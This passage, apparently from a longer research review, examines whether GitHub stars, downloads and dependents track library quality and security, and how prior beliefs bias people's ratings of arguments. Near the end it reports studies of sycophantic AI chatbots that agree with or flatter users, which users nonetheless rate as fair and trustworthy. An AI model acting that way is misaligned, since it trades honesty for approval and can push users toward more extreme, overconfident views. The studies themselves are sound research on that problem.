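Suspicious stars also turn up on well-known projects. Zhang and colleagues called a star anomalous, rather than fake, if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the repository gained at least 50 stars in the same hour. They flagged 27.7% of the stars on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and 16.8% of those on AutoGPT. These figures don't show that anyone bought the stars, since a viral video can also send thousands of newcomers with empty profiles to a page within an hour.

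Buying stars seems to attract few real ones. Hao He and colleagues found that 1% more fake stars in one month went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A larger total of fake stars from earlier months went with slightly fewer new real ones. For real stars, the initial association was about five times as large, and it stayed positive over time. The fake stars may not have caused the later decline, because a maintainer who buys stars may also be neglecting the project.

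Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. They picked 100 of 622 newly listed Python packages at random and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. The typical package gained 20 extra stars from acquaintances alone, or 69 with bought stars included. Over the following five months, neither group had detectably more downloads than the packages left alone. In a preprint of the study, Shen and Sood (2026) add that they found no sign of extra real stars either. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a few dozen bought stars will make a new library popular, but an effect as small as the one He and colleagues measured could easily go unnoticed among 100 packages, and a commercial campaign may add far more than 69 stars.

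Downloads are even easier to fake. Shen and Sood wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 Python packages 100 times, and the official records counted these as human downloads. The inflated counts didn't lead to more downloads by other people.

### Which metric is closest to use

Direct dependents come closest to measuring actual use. Each one is a project whose owner set it up to depend on the library, and neither a busy build server nor a viral video can add thousands of them by accident. This conclusion is based on how dependents are counted, because Koch and colleagues didn't compare dependents with deployments. It applies best to libraries with many public users. For a library that companies mostly use in private, downloads may be the only sign of use, and a steady rise over several months is more informative than the total.

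None of the three metrics records a judgement of the code. A person can star a library before reading it, a download may come from an expert reviewer or an automated script, and a configuration file lists a library without the reason for choosing it. The counts also don't record bad opinions. A developer who installs a library, finds that it corrupts dates and removes it the same afternoon has still added a download. GitHub has no negative stars, so the developer can't lower the library's star count unless they had already starred it.

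## Whether popular libraries are better built or safer

If developers usually chose the better-built library, popular libraries would tend to have cleaner code and fewer flaws than obscure ones. Researchers who measured the code itself have found almost no link between a library's popularity and how easy its code is to maintain. Popular packages have more reported security flaws, but people also search them much harder.

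### Maintainability

In *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects*, Roehm, Veihelmann and colleagues (2018) randomly sampled 6,897 GitHub projects that had at least 10,000 lines of code and used C, C++, C#, Java or JavaScript. They excluded test code, generated code and copies of other people's libraries, then measured five features that make code harder to understand. They tested whether projects that did better on these measures had more stars or forks.

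| Measure | What it counts | Median | p-value, stars | p-value, forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | Lines in a passage of ten or more statements that also appears elsewhere | 8% | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Long files | Lines in files of more than 750 lines | 37% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Long methods | Lines in methods of more than 75 lines | 18% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Deep nesting | Lines in methods with code more than five levels deep | 3% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
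| Missing comments | Public parts of the code with no explanatory comment | 72% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A method is a named block of code that does one job. Nested code sits inside layers of conditions or loops, so a maintainer has to keep all of them in mind.

Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the one observed. Roehm and colleagues required a value below 0.01, and none of the ten was that low. The lowest was 0.021, for the association between duplicated code and stars. Across ten independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about a fifth of the time.

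Most of the projects had no stars, although the most popular had 19,200, so the result is better evidence about obscure projects than about the choice between two libraries with thousands of stars each. The five measures also miss a lot, since a program can have short methods and plenty of comments and still have a confusing design.

In *Is Popularity a Measure of Quality?*, Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2014) measured the popularity of 2,406 components from Maven, the main Java collection, by counting how often 55,191 open-source projects used them. They compared these counts with nine quality metrics and with the number of likely mistakes, relative to code size, that the program FindBugs detected. In most cases they found no correlation, and component size accounted for the few weak correlations. They suspect that developers choose components for reasons other than engineering quality.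 This fits the sceptics' view, though exposure could explain it as well as convenience could.

Research on phone apps gives a slightly more favourable answer. In *Moderately Mighty*, Opu, Mouri and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how popular 446 open-source Android apps would become from the earliest version of each that they could find. They calculated over a thousand features, most of them measures of the code. Their best models explained only 5% of the variation in user ratings and 8% in yearly downloads.

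Sorting the apps into popular and unpopular ones worked better. The best model placed about 68% of apps on the correct side of 2,000 downloads a year, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models had F1-scores of 0.69 for downloads and 0.72 for ratings, on a scale where the maximum is 1 and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Opu and colleagues conclude that code metrics are useful for this kind of sorting but not sufficient by themselves.

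That conclusion probably overstates the role of the code. The ratings model used five features, including whether the app shows advertisements and whether it is a travel app. The downloads model's features included whether the app asks for access to photos and files. The ratings model was right about 77% of the time, but calling every app popular would have been right 73% of the time. Opu and colleagues also seem to have selected the features using all the apps, including those they later tested the models on, which tends to inflate the scores.

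### Reported vulnerabilities

Popular packages have worse security records than unpopular ones. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) uses data collected in December 2024 on 381,993 packages from Packagist, the main PHP collection. Of these, 777 (0.2%) had ever had a reported vulnerability. On average, those 777 were more popular than the rest on all six metrics, including installs, dependents and stars. They had also released more versions.

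Popularity is still a poor guide to which packages have had vulnerabilities. In Ruohonen and Ramadan's regression, the six popularity metrics and the number of releases together explained about 5% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities.

The coefficient for installs was negative, even though the vulnerable packages had more installs on average. Both can be true because the coefficient compares packages with the same stars, dependents, releases and so on. Among such packages, one with far more installs may be a small utility that other packages install automatically, and so have less code that could contain a mistake. Ruohonen and Ramadan don't test this explanation, but attribute the signs of the coefficients to correlations among the metrics.

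Ruohonen and Ramadan also trained classifiers to identify the vulnerable packages. They scored these by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable packages a classifier recognises and the share of other packages it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.79 using only the number of releases, and 0.84 after adding the six popularity metrics separately. But when they combined the six into a single popularity score, the best result for each type of classifier was lower than with releases alone. Much of the apparent effect of popularity may therefore come from how long and how actively people have worked on a package.

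A score of 0.84 would also be little help to a developer. If the classifier is right about 84% of packages in each group, about 99 in every 100 packages it flags have no reported vulnerability, because vulnerable packages are so rare in the data.

Ruohonen and Ramadan conclude that popular PHP packages have had vulnerabilities more often than unpopular ones, but they stress that their data cover only reported vulnerabilities. They expect many people to doubt that the 381,216 packages without reported vulnerabilities are all free of security problems.

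### Detection bias

Suppose two libraries contain 20 security flaws each. Thousands of companies use one of them, and reviewers find half of its flaws. Few people ever read the code of the other, and reviewers find 5% of its flaws. The published reports then read 10 against 1, although the libraries were equally flawed. This is detection bias, and the general rule is:

reported flaws = actual flaws × share found

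A developer can look up the number of reported flaws in a library, but nobody knows what share of its flaws have been found, so the reports alone can't show which of two libraries has more. The library with fewer flaws can even have more reports, for example if people have reported 4 of a popular library's 8 flaws but only 1 of an obscure library's 20.

Reports can also lead to improvements. If the maintainers in the original example fix every reported flaw and add no new ones, the popular library has 10 flaws left and the obscure one has 19. The popular library, which had ten times as many reports, is then safer, at least for users who install the fixes.

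Data from Debian, a free operating system, suggest that this bias can be large. In *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011), Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues compared installations with reported defects for more than 13,000 Debian packages. They sorted the packages into five equal groups by number of installations. The median number of reported defects rose from 3 in the least installed group to 31 in the most installed.

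Rarely installed packages always had few defect reports, while heavily installed ones could have many or few. Detection bias would produce this pattern, because even a terrible package gets few reports if hardly anyone runs it. A weaker form of the pattern remained when Herraiz and colleagues counted only recent use and only defects that people had confirmed and fixed in 2010.

The Debian analysis didn't control for package size or complexity. The most installed packages may also be the largest and so actually contain more defects. The data therefore show that defect reports rise steeply with installations, but not how much of the rise comes from extra searching for defects.

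In the survey by Alifanov and colleagues, a third of the respondents associated more reported bugs with higher quality. That can be reasonable if the reports show that people use the library and that its maintainers respond, but the number of reports is much less informative without the number of fixes.

### Scanning every package the same way

Running the same scanner on every package removes much of the detection bias, because obscure packages are searched the same way as famous ones. Siavvas, Jankovic and colleagues did this with 20 popular Java libraries in *Is Popularity an Indicator of Software Security?* (2018). They used FindBugs to count security warnings per thousand lines of code, then compared the libraries' rankings by security and by downloads. The more popular libraries ranked slightly worse on security, but the correlation of −0.17 was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

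With only 20 libraries, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.30. All 20 were popular, so the study can't show whether popular libraries differ from obscure ones. Siavvas and colleagues also counted some performance warnings as security problems.

Ruohonen and Ramadan present their result as a failure to replicate that of Siavvas and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. Siavvas and colleagues counted a scanner's warnings relative to the amount of code, while Ruohonen and Ramadan counted vulnerabilities that people had reported. Popular packages could have more reports and still be no worse per line of code.

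A much larger scan covered servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools such as files, databases and calendars. These servers are programs that people publish and install much like libraries, and they run with the user's access to files and networks. The protocol's public registry listed 21,643 of them in August 2026. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) obtained code for 14,353 and scanned it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. The scanner flagged 11.1% of the servers for at least one serious problem, most often for leaving a network connection open without checking who was using it.

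The rank correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings was effectively zero (0.008). Kraishan then used logistic regression to estimate how stars relate to the odds of a serious finding, controlling for code size, age and three other factors. Each 2.7-fold increase in the star count plus one multiplied those odds by about 0.78. By this estimate, a server with 1,000 stars has roughly a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none.

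Both results can be true because popular servers also tend to be larger, and a larger program has more places for something to go wrong. In the same regression, each unit of log files (the number of code files, on the same scale) multiplied the odds of a serious finding by 1.94. Suppose two servers are the same age, but one has 9 stars and 9 files while the other has 99 stars and 23 files. The extra stars multiply the odds by 0.56, and the extra files multiply them by 1.79. Since 0.56 × 1.79 is almost exactly 1, the two servers are about equally likely to have a serious finding. If most servers followed this pattern, stars would have no correlation with findings overall, even though they were associated with lower risk among servers of equal size.

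The raw correlation is the better figure for judging whether popular servers are safer in general, because a popular server comes with its extra code. The adjusted figure is more relevant to a choice between two servers of similar size that do the same job. Even then, stars are weak evidence, because all six factors in the model together explained little of the variation in risk. The model's pseudo-R², which is roughly the share of variation explained, was 0.05.

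A change to a server's description or network address, but not its name, was a more informative public sign. Servers with such a change had about three times the odds of a serious finding, though that comparison didn't control for size.

Kraishan also divided the servers into tenths by popularity. The top tenth had the smallest share of servers with a serious finding, at 7.5%, and the second-lowest tenth had the largest, at 18.6%. Kraishan suggests that servers in the second-lowest tenth may attract users but not reviewers. But 7,156 of the servers, or almost half, have no stars. If Kraishan ranked the servers by stars alone, the bottom four tenths contain only servers with no stars, so popularity can't explain the differences between them.

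Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real problems. This share, called precision, was 93% for one kind of weakness and 17% for another. Only one person checked the findings, so we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed. After allowing for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the servers have a serious problem, rather than 11.1%.

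False alarms could hide a real link between popularity and safety. If they occurred at random, they would pull any correlation towards zero. If they were more common in large programs, they would also make popular servers look worse than they are. Kraishan found only 2 missed problems in a sample of 120 files that the scanner had passed, but both the scanner and a quick reading can miss a flaw that doesn't match a known pattern.

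These scans reflect underlying security better than vulnerability reports do, but they still don't measure it. The scans don't show whether an attacker could reach a weakness, and a scanner finds only the kinds of weakness it was designed to find. The large gap in reported vulnerabilities doesn't appear in the scans, which is what we would expect if detection bias caused the gap. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different kinds of software.

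### Many users and many eyes

Many programmers expect popular software to be safer because of Linus's law, which *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) quotes as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The idea is that if enough people look, a bug that baffles one person will be obvious to another.

Popularity doesn't guarantee that somebody will spot a flaw in time. OpenSSL, a widely used library for secure communication, contained a flaw called Heartbleed. The code failed to check its input properly, which let attackers retrieve sensitive information.

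Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2023), in *(Nothing But) Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow*, distinguished the number of people who use a package from the number who look at its code. They studied 7,162 npm packages, each with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. They measured scrutiny, meaning critical attention to a package's code, mainly by its contributors, who represent attention from insiders, and its forks, which represent attention from outsiders.

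Across projects, the share of recorded code changes whose descriptions mention a bug had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the number of contributors and 0.48 with the number of forks, but only −0.04 with downloads. Projects with more contributors therefore tended to devote more of their effort to bugs, while projects with more downloads did not. A package such as is-number can have a huge number of users but very few people checking its code.

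This doesn't prove that scrutiny makes packages safer, because a package with more bugs also needs more fixes. Popularity may still attract some of the scrutiny. *Understanding the Popularity of Packages in Maven Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 103,315 Java packages, reports strong links among stars, forks and contributors.

Wyss and colleagues also divided each project's number of GitHub issues, which are often bug reports, by its weekly downloads. Issues per download fell as downloads rose, with a correlation of −0.49, or −0.77 after they controlled for contributors and forks. Much of this may be arithmetic rather than evidence that users of popular packages run into fewer problems. If two packages have 50 issues each, and one has 100,000 weekly downloads while the other has 10 million, the second has a hundredth as many issues per download, whatever its quality. Many downloads also come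 from build servers, which rarely file bug reports.

More people working on the code may also create flaws. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* cites a study in which files that at least nine developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. But the files that many people change are probably larger and more important, and people may search them for flaws more often. Changing a file is also different from reviewing it. In the study by Roehm and colleagues, about half of the projects had a single contributor, and their code was no less maintainable than code written by teams.

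Popularity could still help if maintainers fix popular packages faster, as the finding cited in *DCI* suggests they do. But users can't easily install a fix until the maintainers release a new version, and in an open-source project attackers can read the fix in the meantime. *Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams, 2021) found a median delay of under four days between fix and release for packages in seven collections.

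Packages with more dependents had slightly shorter delays, with an overall correlation of −0.10. The correlation ranged from −0.30 for Python packages to 0.10 for PHP packages, where those with more dependents had slightly longer delays. More dependents weren't associated with faster entry into public vulnerability databases, and packages that mentioned the fix in their release notes had no more dependents than those that didn't. Imtiaz and colleagues used dependent counts from September 2021 because they had none from the time of each release. If a package's use changed a lot between its release and that date, the measured correlation could be weaker than the true one.

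### What AI searches do to the counts

AI tools have made it much cheaper to search code for flaws, and the number of flaws they found rose sharply in 2026. Whether cheaper searches reduce detection bias depends on which libraries people search.

In the example with 20 flaws in each library, the maintainers had fixed the reported flaws, leaving 10 in the popular library and 19 in the obscure one. An AI tool that finds 80% of the remaining flaws would find 8 more in the popular library and about 15 more in the obscure one. The total numbers of flaws found would then be 18 and about 16, which are nearly equal, as the original numbers of flaws were. A developer who looked only at the new reports would think the obscure library was worse, and it did have more flaws left after the earlier reviews.

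If people run the tool only on the popular library, the totals become 18 and 1, and the bias gets worse. This could easily happen. Ruohonen and Ramadan point out that funders have used popularity metrics to choose which open-source projects get money for security work, including audits, and that researchers have used them to choose projects for large automated scans. They expect this may strengthen the link between popularity and reported vulnerabilities.

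Vulnerability counts from different years are also hard to compare because searching has become easier. The PHP data end in December 2024, before the surge. A package with one reported vulnerability then and ten now may have become less secure, or someone may have searched it properly for the first time. A developer comparing two libraries would need to know whether both had been searched with similar thoroughness and how many of the reported vulnerabilities were real.

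The developer would also need to know how many of the flaws the maintainers had fixed. Several paid maintainers of a popular library might deal with 8 new reports in a week, while a volunteer who looks after the obscure library alone might need months to deal with 15. If the reports become public before the fixes are ready, attackers can use them.

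## How readers judge arguments they already accept or reject

Researchers can run the same scanner on every software library, but they have no such tool for measuring the strength of an essay. Psychologists instead write strong and weak arguments themselves and ask people whose beliefs they know to rate the arguments. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) used this method and found that ratings depended on both the quality of the argument and the reader's prior belief, with belief having the larger effect.

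### Prior belief against argument quality

Deans-Browne and Singmann recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read a short argument about each claim and rated the argument's quality.

In the experiments described in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), the good arguments gave strong evidence, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States and 22 similar countries. The bad ones restated the claim as a reason for itself, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the experiments, 49 other people compared the two kinds side by side to check that the good arguments seemed better.

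In the first experiment, participants rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones. But the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was roughly three times as large. This tendency to rate an argument higher when people already accept its conclusion is called the belief-consistency effect.

Participants who stated their beliefs first might have thought those beliefs were supposed to affect their ratings of the arguments. So half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments first, and the order made no apparent difference.

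The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and some of its arguments were inconsistent, with evidence on both sides. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. This is the most convincing of the three results, because both groups saw almost the same evidence.

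In a follow-up study, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 participants rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 7 and the quality of each argument from 1 to 6. Each extra point of belief in the conclusion added 0.20 points to the quality rating, or 1.2 points from the bottom of the belief scale to the top. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones.

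The researchers found no sign that quality mattered more to one side than to the other, so the two effects can be added. The table compares a reader who rates a claim 2 out of 7 with one who rates it 6. Each number is the quality rating minus the first reader's rating of the inconsistent argument.

| Reader | Inconsistent argument | Good argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the claim (2 out of 7) | 0 | +0.68 |
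| Accepts the claim (6 out of 7) | +0.80 | +1.48 |

The reader who accepts the claim rates the inconsistent argument slightly higher than the other reader rates the good one. But both readers prefer the good argument by the same margin. This counts against the sceptics, because quality would make no difference if people rated arguments purely by agreement. When two essays argue for the same conclusion to the same audience, the better one should get higher ratings. Ratings are a much worse guide to quality when the essays reach opposite conclusions, because the audience's beliefs can easily outweigh the difference in quality.

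Belief has a larger effect than quality, but how much larger depends on which readers and arguments the researchers compare. The 1.2-point difference is between people at opposite ends of the scale, and two readers one step apart would differ by only 0.2. The effect of quality depends on how bad the bad arguments are. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 people rated inconsistent arguments above appeals to authority, such as one that relied on Joe Biden's support for legal abortion. An experiment that compared good arguments only with appeals to authority would have found a larger effect of quality.

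The published ratios vary too. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues put the ratio at around 2.5 in the original task, rather than three, and it was about 1.8 in the 2025 follow-up. The follow-up's margins of error are wide enough that belief and quality could have equal effects. The safest conclusion from these experiments is that belief matters at least as much as quality for short political arguments.

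### Why unwelcome arguments seem weaker

In the best-known experiment on this effect, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 24 people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and 24 who believed that it doesn't. Everyone read short descriptions of two studies, one supporting each view, with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing. Lord and his colleagues suggested that people accept welcome evidence at face value but look hard for faults in unwelcome evidence.

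Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this suggestion into a step-by-step model. Reading an argument automatically brings some of the reader's beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for facts and arguments against it, and whatever they find lowers their opinion of it. An argument that fits the reader's beliefs doesn't prompt this search.

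The disconfirmation model predicts that people will spend longer on unwelcome arguments and think of more objections to them. A simpler explanation is that people know more facts on their own side. If so, they should have about as many thoughts about a welcome argument as about an unwelcome one.

Edwards and Smith tested this with 54 University of Michigan students, whose opinions they had recorded four to six weeks earlier. The students read 14 arguments, one for and one against each of seven policies. Each argument had a conclusion and a single reason, for example that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge how well the conclusion followed from the reason, whether or not they agreed with it.

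On five of the seven issues, students took significantly longer to read unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and rated them about half as strong. Afterwards, the students had three minutes to list their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue, and on the same five issues they wrote more refutations when they disagreed with the conclusion. The effect didn't appear for executing murderers under 16 or for random checks of drivers' blood alcohol, perhaps because the students knew less about those issues.

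Students gave their opinions weeks before they read the arguments, so the arguments are unlikely to have shaped those opinions. The evidence that students searched for objections is weaker, because they listed their thoughts after rating the arguments. The lists show that objections came easily to mind, but they don't prove that those objections lowered the ratings.

In a second experiment, 85 Brown University students with roughly average factual knowledge of the death penalty read a single argument against it. Students who disagreed with the argument rated it much lower than those who agreed, and those with strong feelings about the issue rated it lowest. So the effect doesn't seem to come only from differences in knowledge.

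Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought arguments that gave only one reason were too mild to provoke a strong reaction, so they took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real interest groups and political parties. In two studies, with 126 and 136 students, each participant rated four arguments for a policy and four against it on a scale from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked participants to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

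Even so, prior attitudes explained 20% to 30% of the variation in how far participants favoured one side's arguments over the other's. The figure was 32% to 54% among the third of participants who knew most about politics. Among the third who knew least, attitudes had no significant effect in three of the four comparisons, and the same was true of the third with the weakest attitudes.

The reading times fit the disconfirmation model. On average, participants spent only one or two seconds longer on unwelcome arguments, but those with more knowledge or stronger attitudes spent four to seven seconds longer. In the second study, participants also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. They listed far more thoughts about unwelcome arguments, almost all of them critical, than about welcome ones.

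These results give reason to doubt that informed readers vote on merit. Knowledge helps readers notice real flaws, but it also helps them find objections to any argument for the other side. The participants with the least knowledge were less biased, but that doesn't make them good judges, since they may have had fewer objections to offer.

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979 that reading both studies had made people's views more extreme. Taber and Lodge also criticised them for asking participants whether their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. That criticism doesn't affect the finding that each side rated the study that supported its view as more convincing.

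None of these experiments controlled how much people thought. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) gave some of their American participants only 28 seconds per argument and a pattern of dots to remember while they read, and let the rest take as long as they liked. With time to think, people who believed in human-caused climate change agreed less with sceptical arguments, while people who didn't believe in it agreed more. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers found no sign that extra thought increased the influence of political party.

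So thinking can bring people's judgements closer to their prior beliefs, as the disconfirmation model predicts. But it also made the climate sceptics agree more with arguments they welcomed, which that model doesn't explain. Thinking made no detectable difference to anyone's view of the arguments for climate change. Bago and colleagues suspect that people had already heard those arguments and made up their minds. In a further survey of 4,733 people, extra thought tended to matter most for the least familiar arguments. But the participants were rating how far they agreed with an argument, which is not quite the same as rating its quality.

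Perhaps readers rate welcome arguments higher because of what they already know. An argument for gun control may remind a supporter of other reasons for it, which the supporter then mistakes for part of the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this in their follow-up by giving participants a surprise memory test after the ratings. It had ten statements for each argument, only some of which participants had read. If this explanation were right, participants should have claimed to recognise more statements for welcome arguments, including both statements they had read and statements they hadn't.

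Belief didn't affect memory in the same way for all the arguments, so this explanation failed. The researchers think people may rely on their beliefs only when remembering is difficult. A reader could still give an argument credit for outside evidence while knowing that the text didn't mention it, and a memory test wouldn't detect that.

### Poorer judgement or a higher bar

A reader may give unwelcome arguments low ratings because they can't tell which are sound, or because they can tell but demand more before accepting any of them. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, used signal detection theory to separate these explanations. Psychologists also use this method to study how well people detect a faint light or sound.

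The participants were students with known opinions about whether spanking is effective and whether television violence causes real violence. They read one-sentence arguments and marked each as acceptable or flawed, depending on whether the reason supported the claim. One flawed argument was that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them.

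Two rates describe how well a reader does at this task. The hit rate is the share of sound arguments that the reader accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of unsound ones. Wolfe and Kurby illustrate the method with invented readers, including these two:

| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
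| Strict | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

C = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A higher C means the reader is stricter about accepting arguments of either kind. The two readers in the table are equally good at telling the arguments apart, but the strict one accepts fewer of both kinds.

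In the first two experiments, with 40 and 118 students, belief had no detectable effect on d′. Students were about as good at judging arguments they disagreed with as arguments they agreed with, and students with neutral views did no better than the rest. But C was higher for arguments with unwelcome conclusions, meaning that students accepted fewer of them, whether they were sound or not. A third experiment gave the same result.

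This agrees with the follow-up by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, in which quality made the same difference to both sides. It also gives some reason to doubt that people who read unwelcome arguments more slowly were catching more of the real flaws. If they were, they should have been better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and Wolfe and Kurby found no sign of that. But the arguments in their study were only a sentence long, so a careful reader had little to find.

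A higher bar also changes how strong a reader's approval is as evidence. The lenient reader is twice as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one (80% against 40%), so approval from that reader has a likelihood ratio of 2. For the strict reader the ratio is 3 (60% against 20%). If people are lenient with their own side and strict with the other, an opponent's approval is therefore better evidence that an argument is sound than a supporter's. A supporter's rejection, however, is better evidence that it is unsound than an opponent's, because rejection by the lenient reader divides the odds that the argument is sound by three, while rejection by the strict reader only halves them.

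Students who were better at the task weren't reliably less prone to the effect. In their second experiment, Wolfe and Kurby found that students with a higher d′ changed their threshold less in only one of four comparisons. They also describe an earlier study by Stanovich and West, in which people whose ratings were closer to experts' relied less on their own beliefs. Skill at judging arguments may therefore help a little, although Taber and Lodge's results suggest that political knowledge doesn't.

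The effect may be stronger on one side of an issue than on the other. In *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* (Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress, 2016), 349 people in four studies could rate six arguments about either free online university courses or learning with mobile devices. The arguments ranged from strongly against the technology to strongly in favour of it. In every study, people who liked the technology rated all three favourable arguments as more convincing than people who disliked it did. Attitudes made a clear difference to ratings of the critical arguments in only three of twelve comparisons.

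Enthusiasts did not rate the criticisms lower than sceptics did, which suggests they were not searching for faults in whatever they disagreed with. Perhaps few people felt strongly enough about online courses to do so.

### When researchers control the agreement

In all of these experiments, the researchers relied on beliefs people already held. Supporters and opponents of gun control may also differ in what they know and whom they trust, and those differences could affect their ratings. With AI chatbots, researchers can control agreement more directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that takes their side or one that doesn't.

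*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A sycophantic chatbot is one that agrees with its users or flatters them too much. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a personal conflict whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took this person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was instructed either to take their side or not to.

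Participants rated the replies that took their side about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and they trusted the source more. So in the imagined conflicts, people preferred the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. Many also described the chatbots that sided with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

One experiment also compared warm, human-like replies with replies in a neutral tone. Tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so friendliness alone probably doesn't explain the preference. But Cheng and colleagues didn't include a reply that took neither side, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from people rewarding agreement and how much from their punishing criticism. The replies also judged the reader's own behaviour, and being told that you treated a friend badly is more unpleasant than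 reading an essay you disagree with.

Political conversations are a closer match to essays. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, on four political topics and with four AI models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged their beliefs, and saw the first kind as unbiased and the second as highly biased. Someone who sincerely votes for an essay because it seems fair may therefore be responding to its agreement with their views.

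Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed talking to agreeable chatbots because the chatbots validated their views, but that the one-sided selection of facts made those views more extreme and more certain. An essay can also present one-sided facts, even if it doesn't flatter the reader.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policies, including the four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same AI model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two versions had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees, and the independent version had instructions to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. Participants rated the independent version 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary version.

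The extra-agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one. In a separate test, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, against 55% for the independent version, so adding more agreement may have made little difference to users. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the independent version finished with the right one 82% of the time, against 60% for the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the independent version's disagreement or the way it was expressed, because their instructions changed both.

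In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that when a chatbot was already friendly, agreeing with the user made it seem less authentic, and people trusted it less. Readers are probably less likely to suspect flattery in an essay, since the writer didn't know what each reader believes.

### From short arguments to long essays

Most of the arguments participants rated were between one sentence and 75 words long. A long essay gives its author room to answer a hostile reader's objections, which might weaken the effect of prior belief, but it also gives that reader more statements to object to. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

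The topics were mostly political, and people may rely less on prior belief when they don't feel strongly about a topic. The uneven results for online courses suggest this, although Koehler found a similar effect of prior belief among scientists judging research.

The participants were mostly students or people paid to answer questions online. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues excluded 34 of their 187 participants for failing attention checks. People who skim an argument may rate it by its conclusion, so someone who spends twenty minutes on an essay may give more weight to its evidence. But Taber and Lodge's most biased participants also spent the longest on arguments they disagreed with, so reading more carefully might not make people less biased.

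The belief-consistency effect is well supported, since several independent teams have found it over more than four decades. The comparison with argument quality in the 2025 experiments has less support. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one successful replication, by the same research group.

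Probably the most important difference is that people choose which essays to read. In another part of their studies, Taber and Lodge showed participants a grid of 16 hidden arguments, labelled only with the organisations that had made them. The researchers let participants open eight and asked them to be even-handed. The most knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. For example, those in this group who opposed stricter gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party, and two from the other side.

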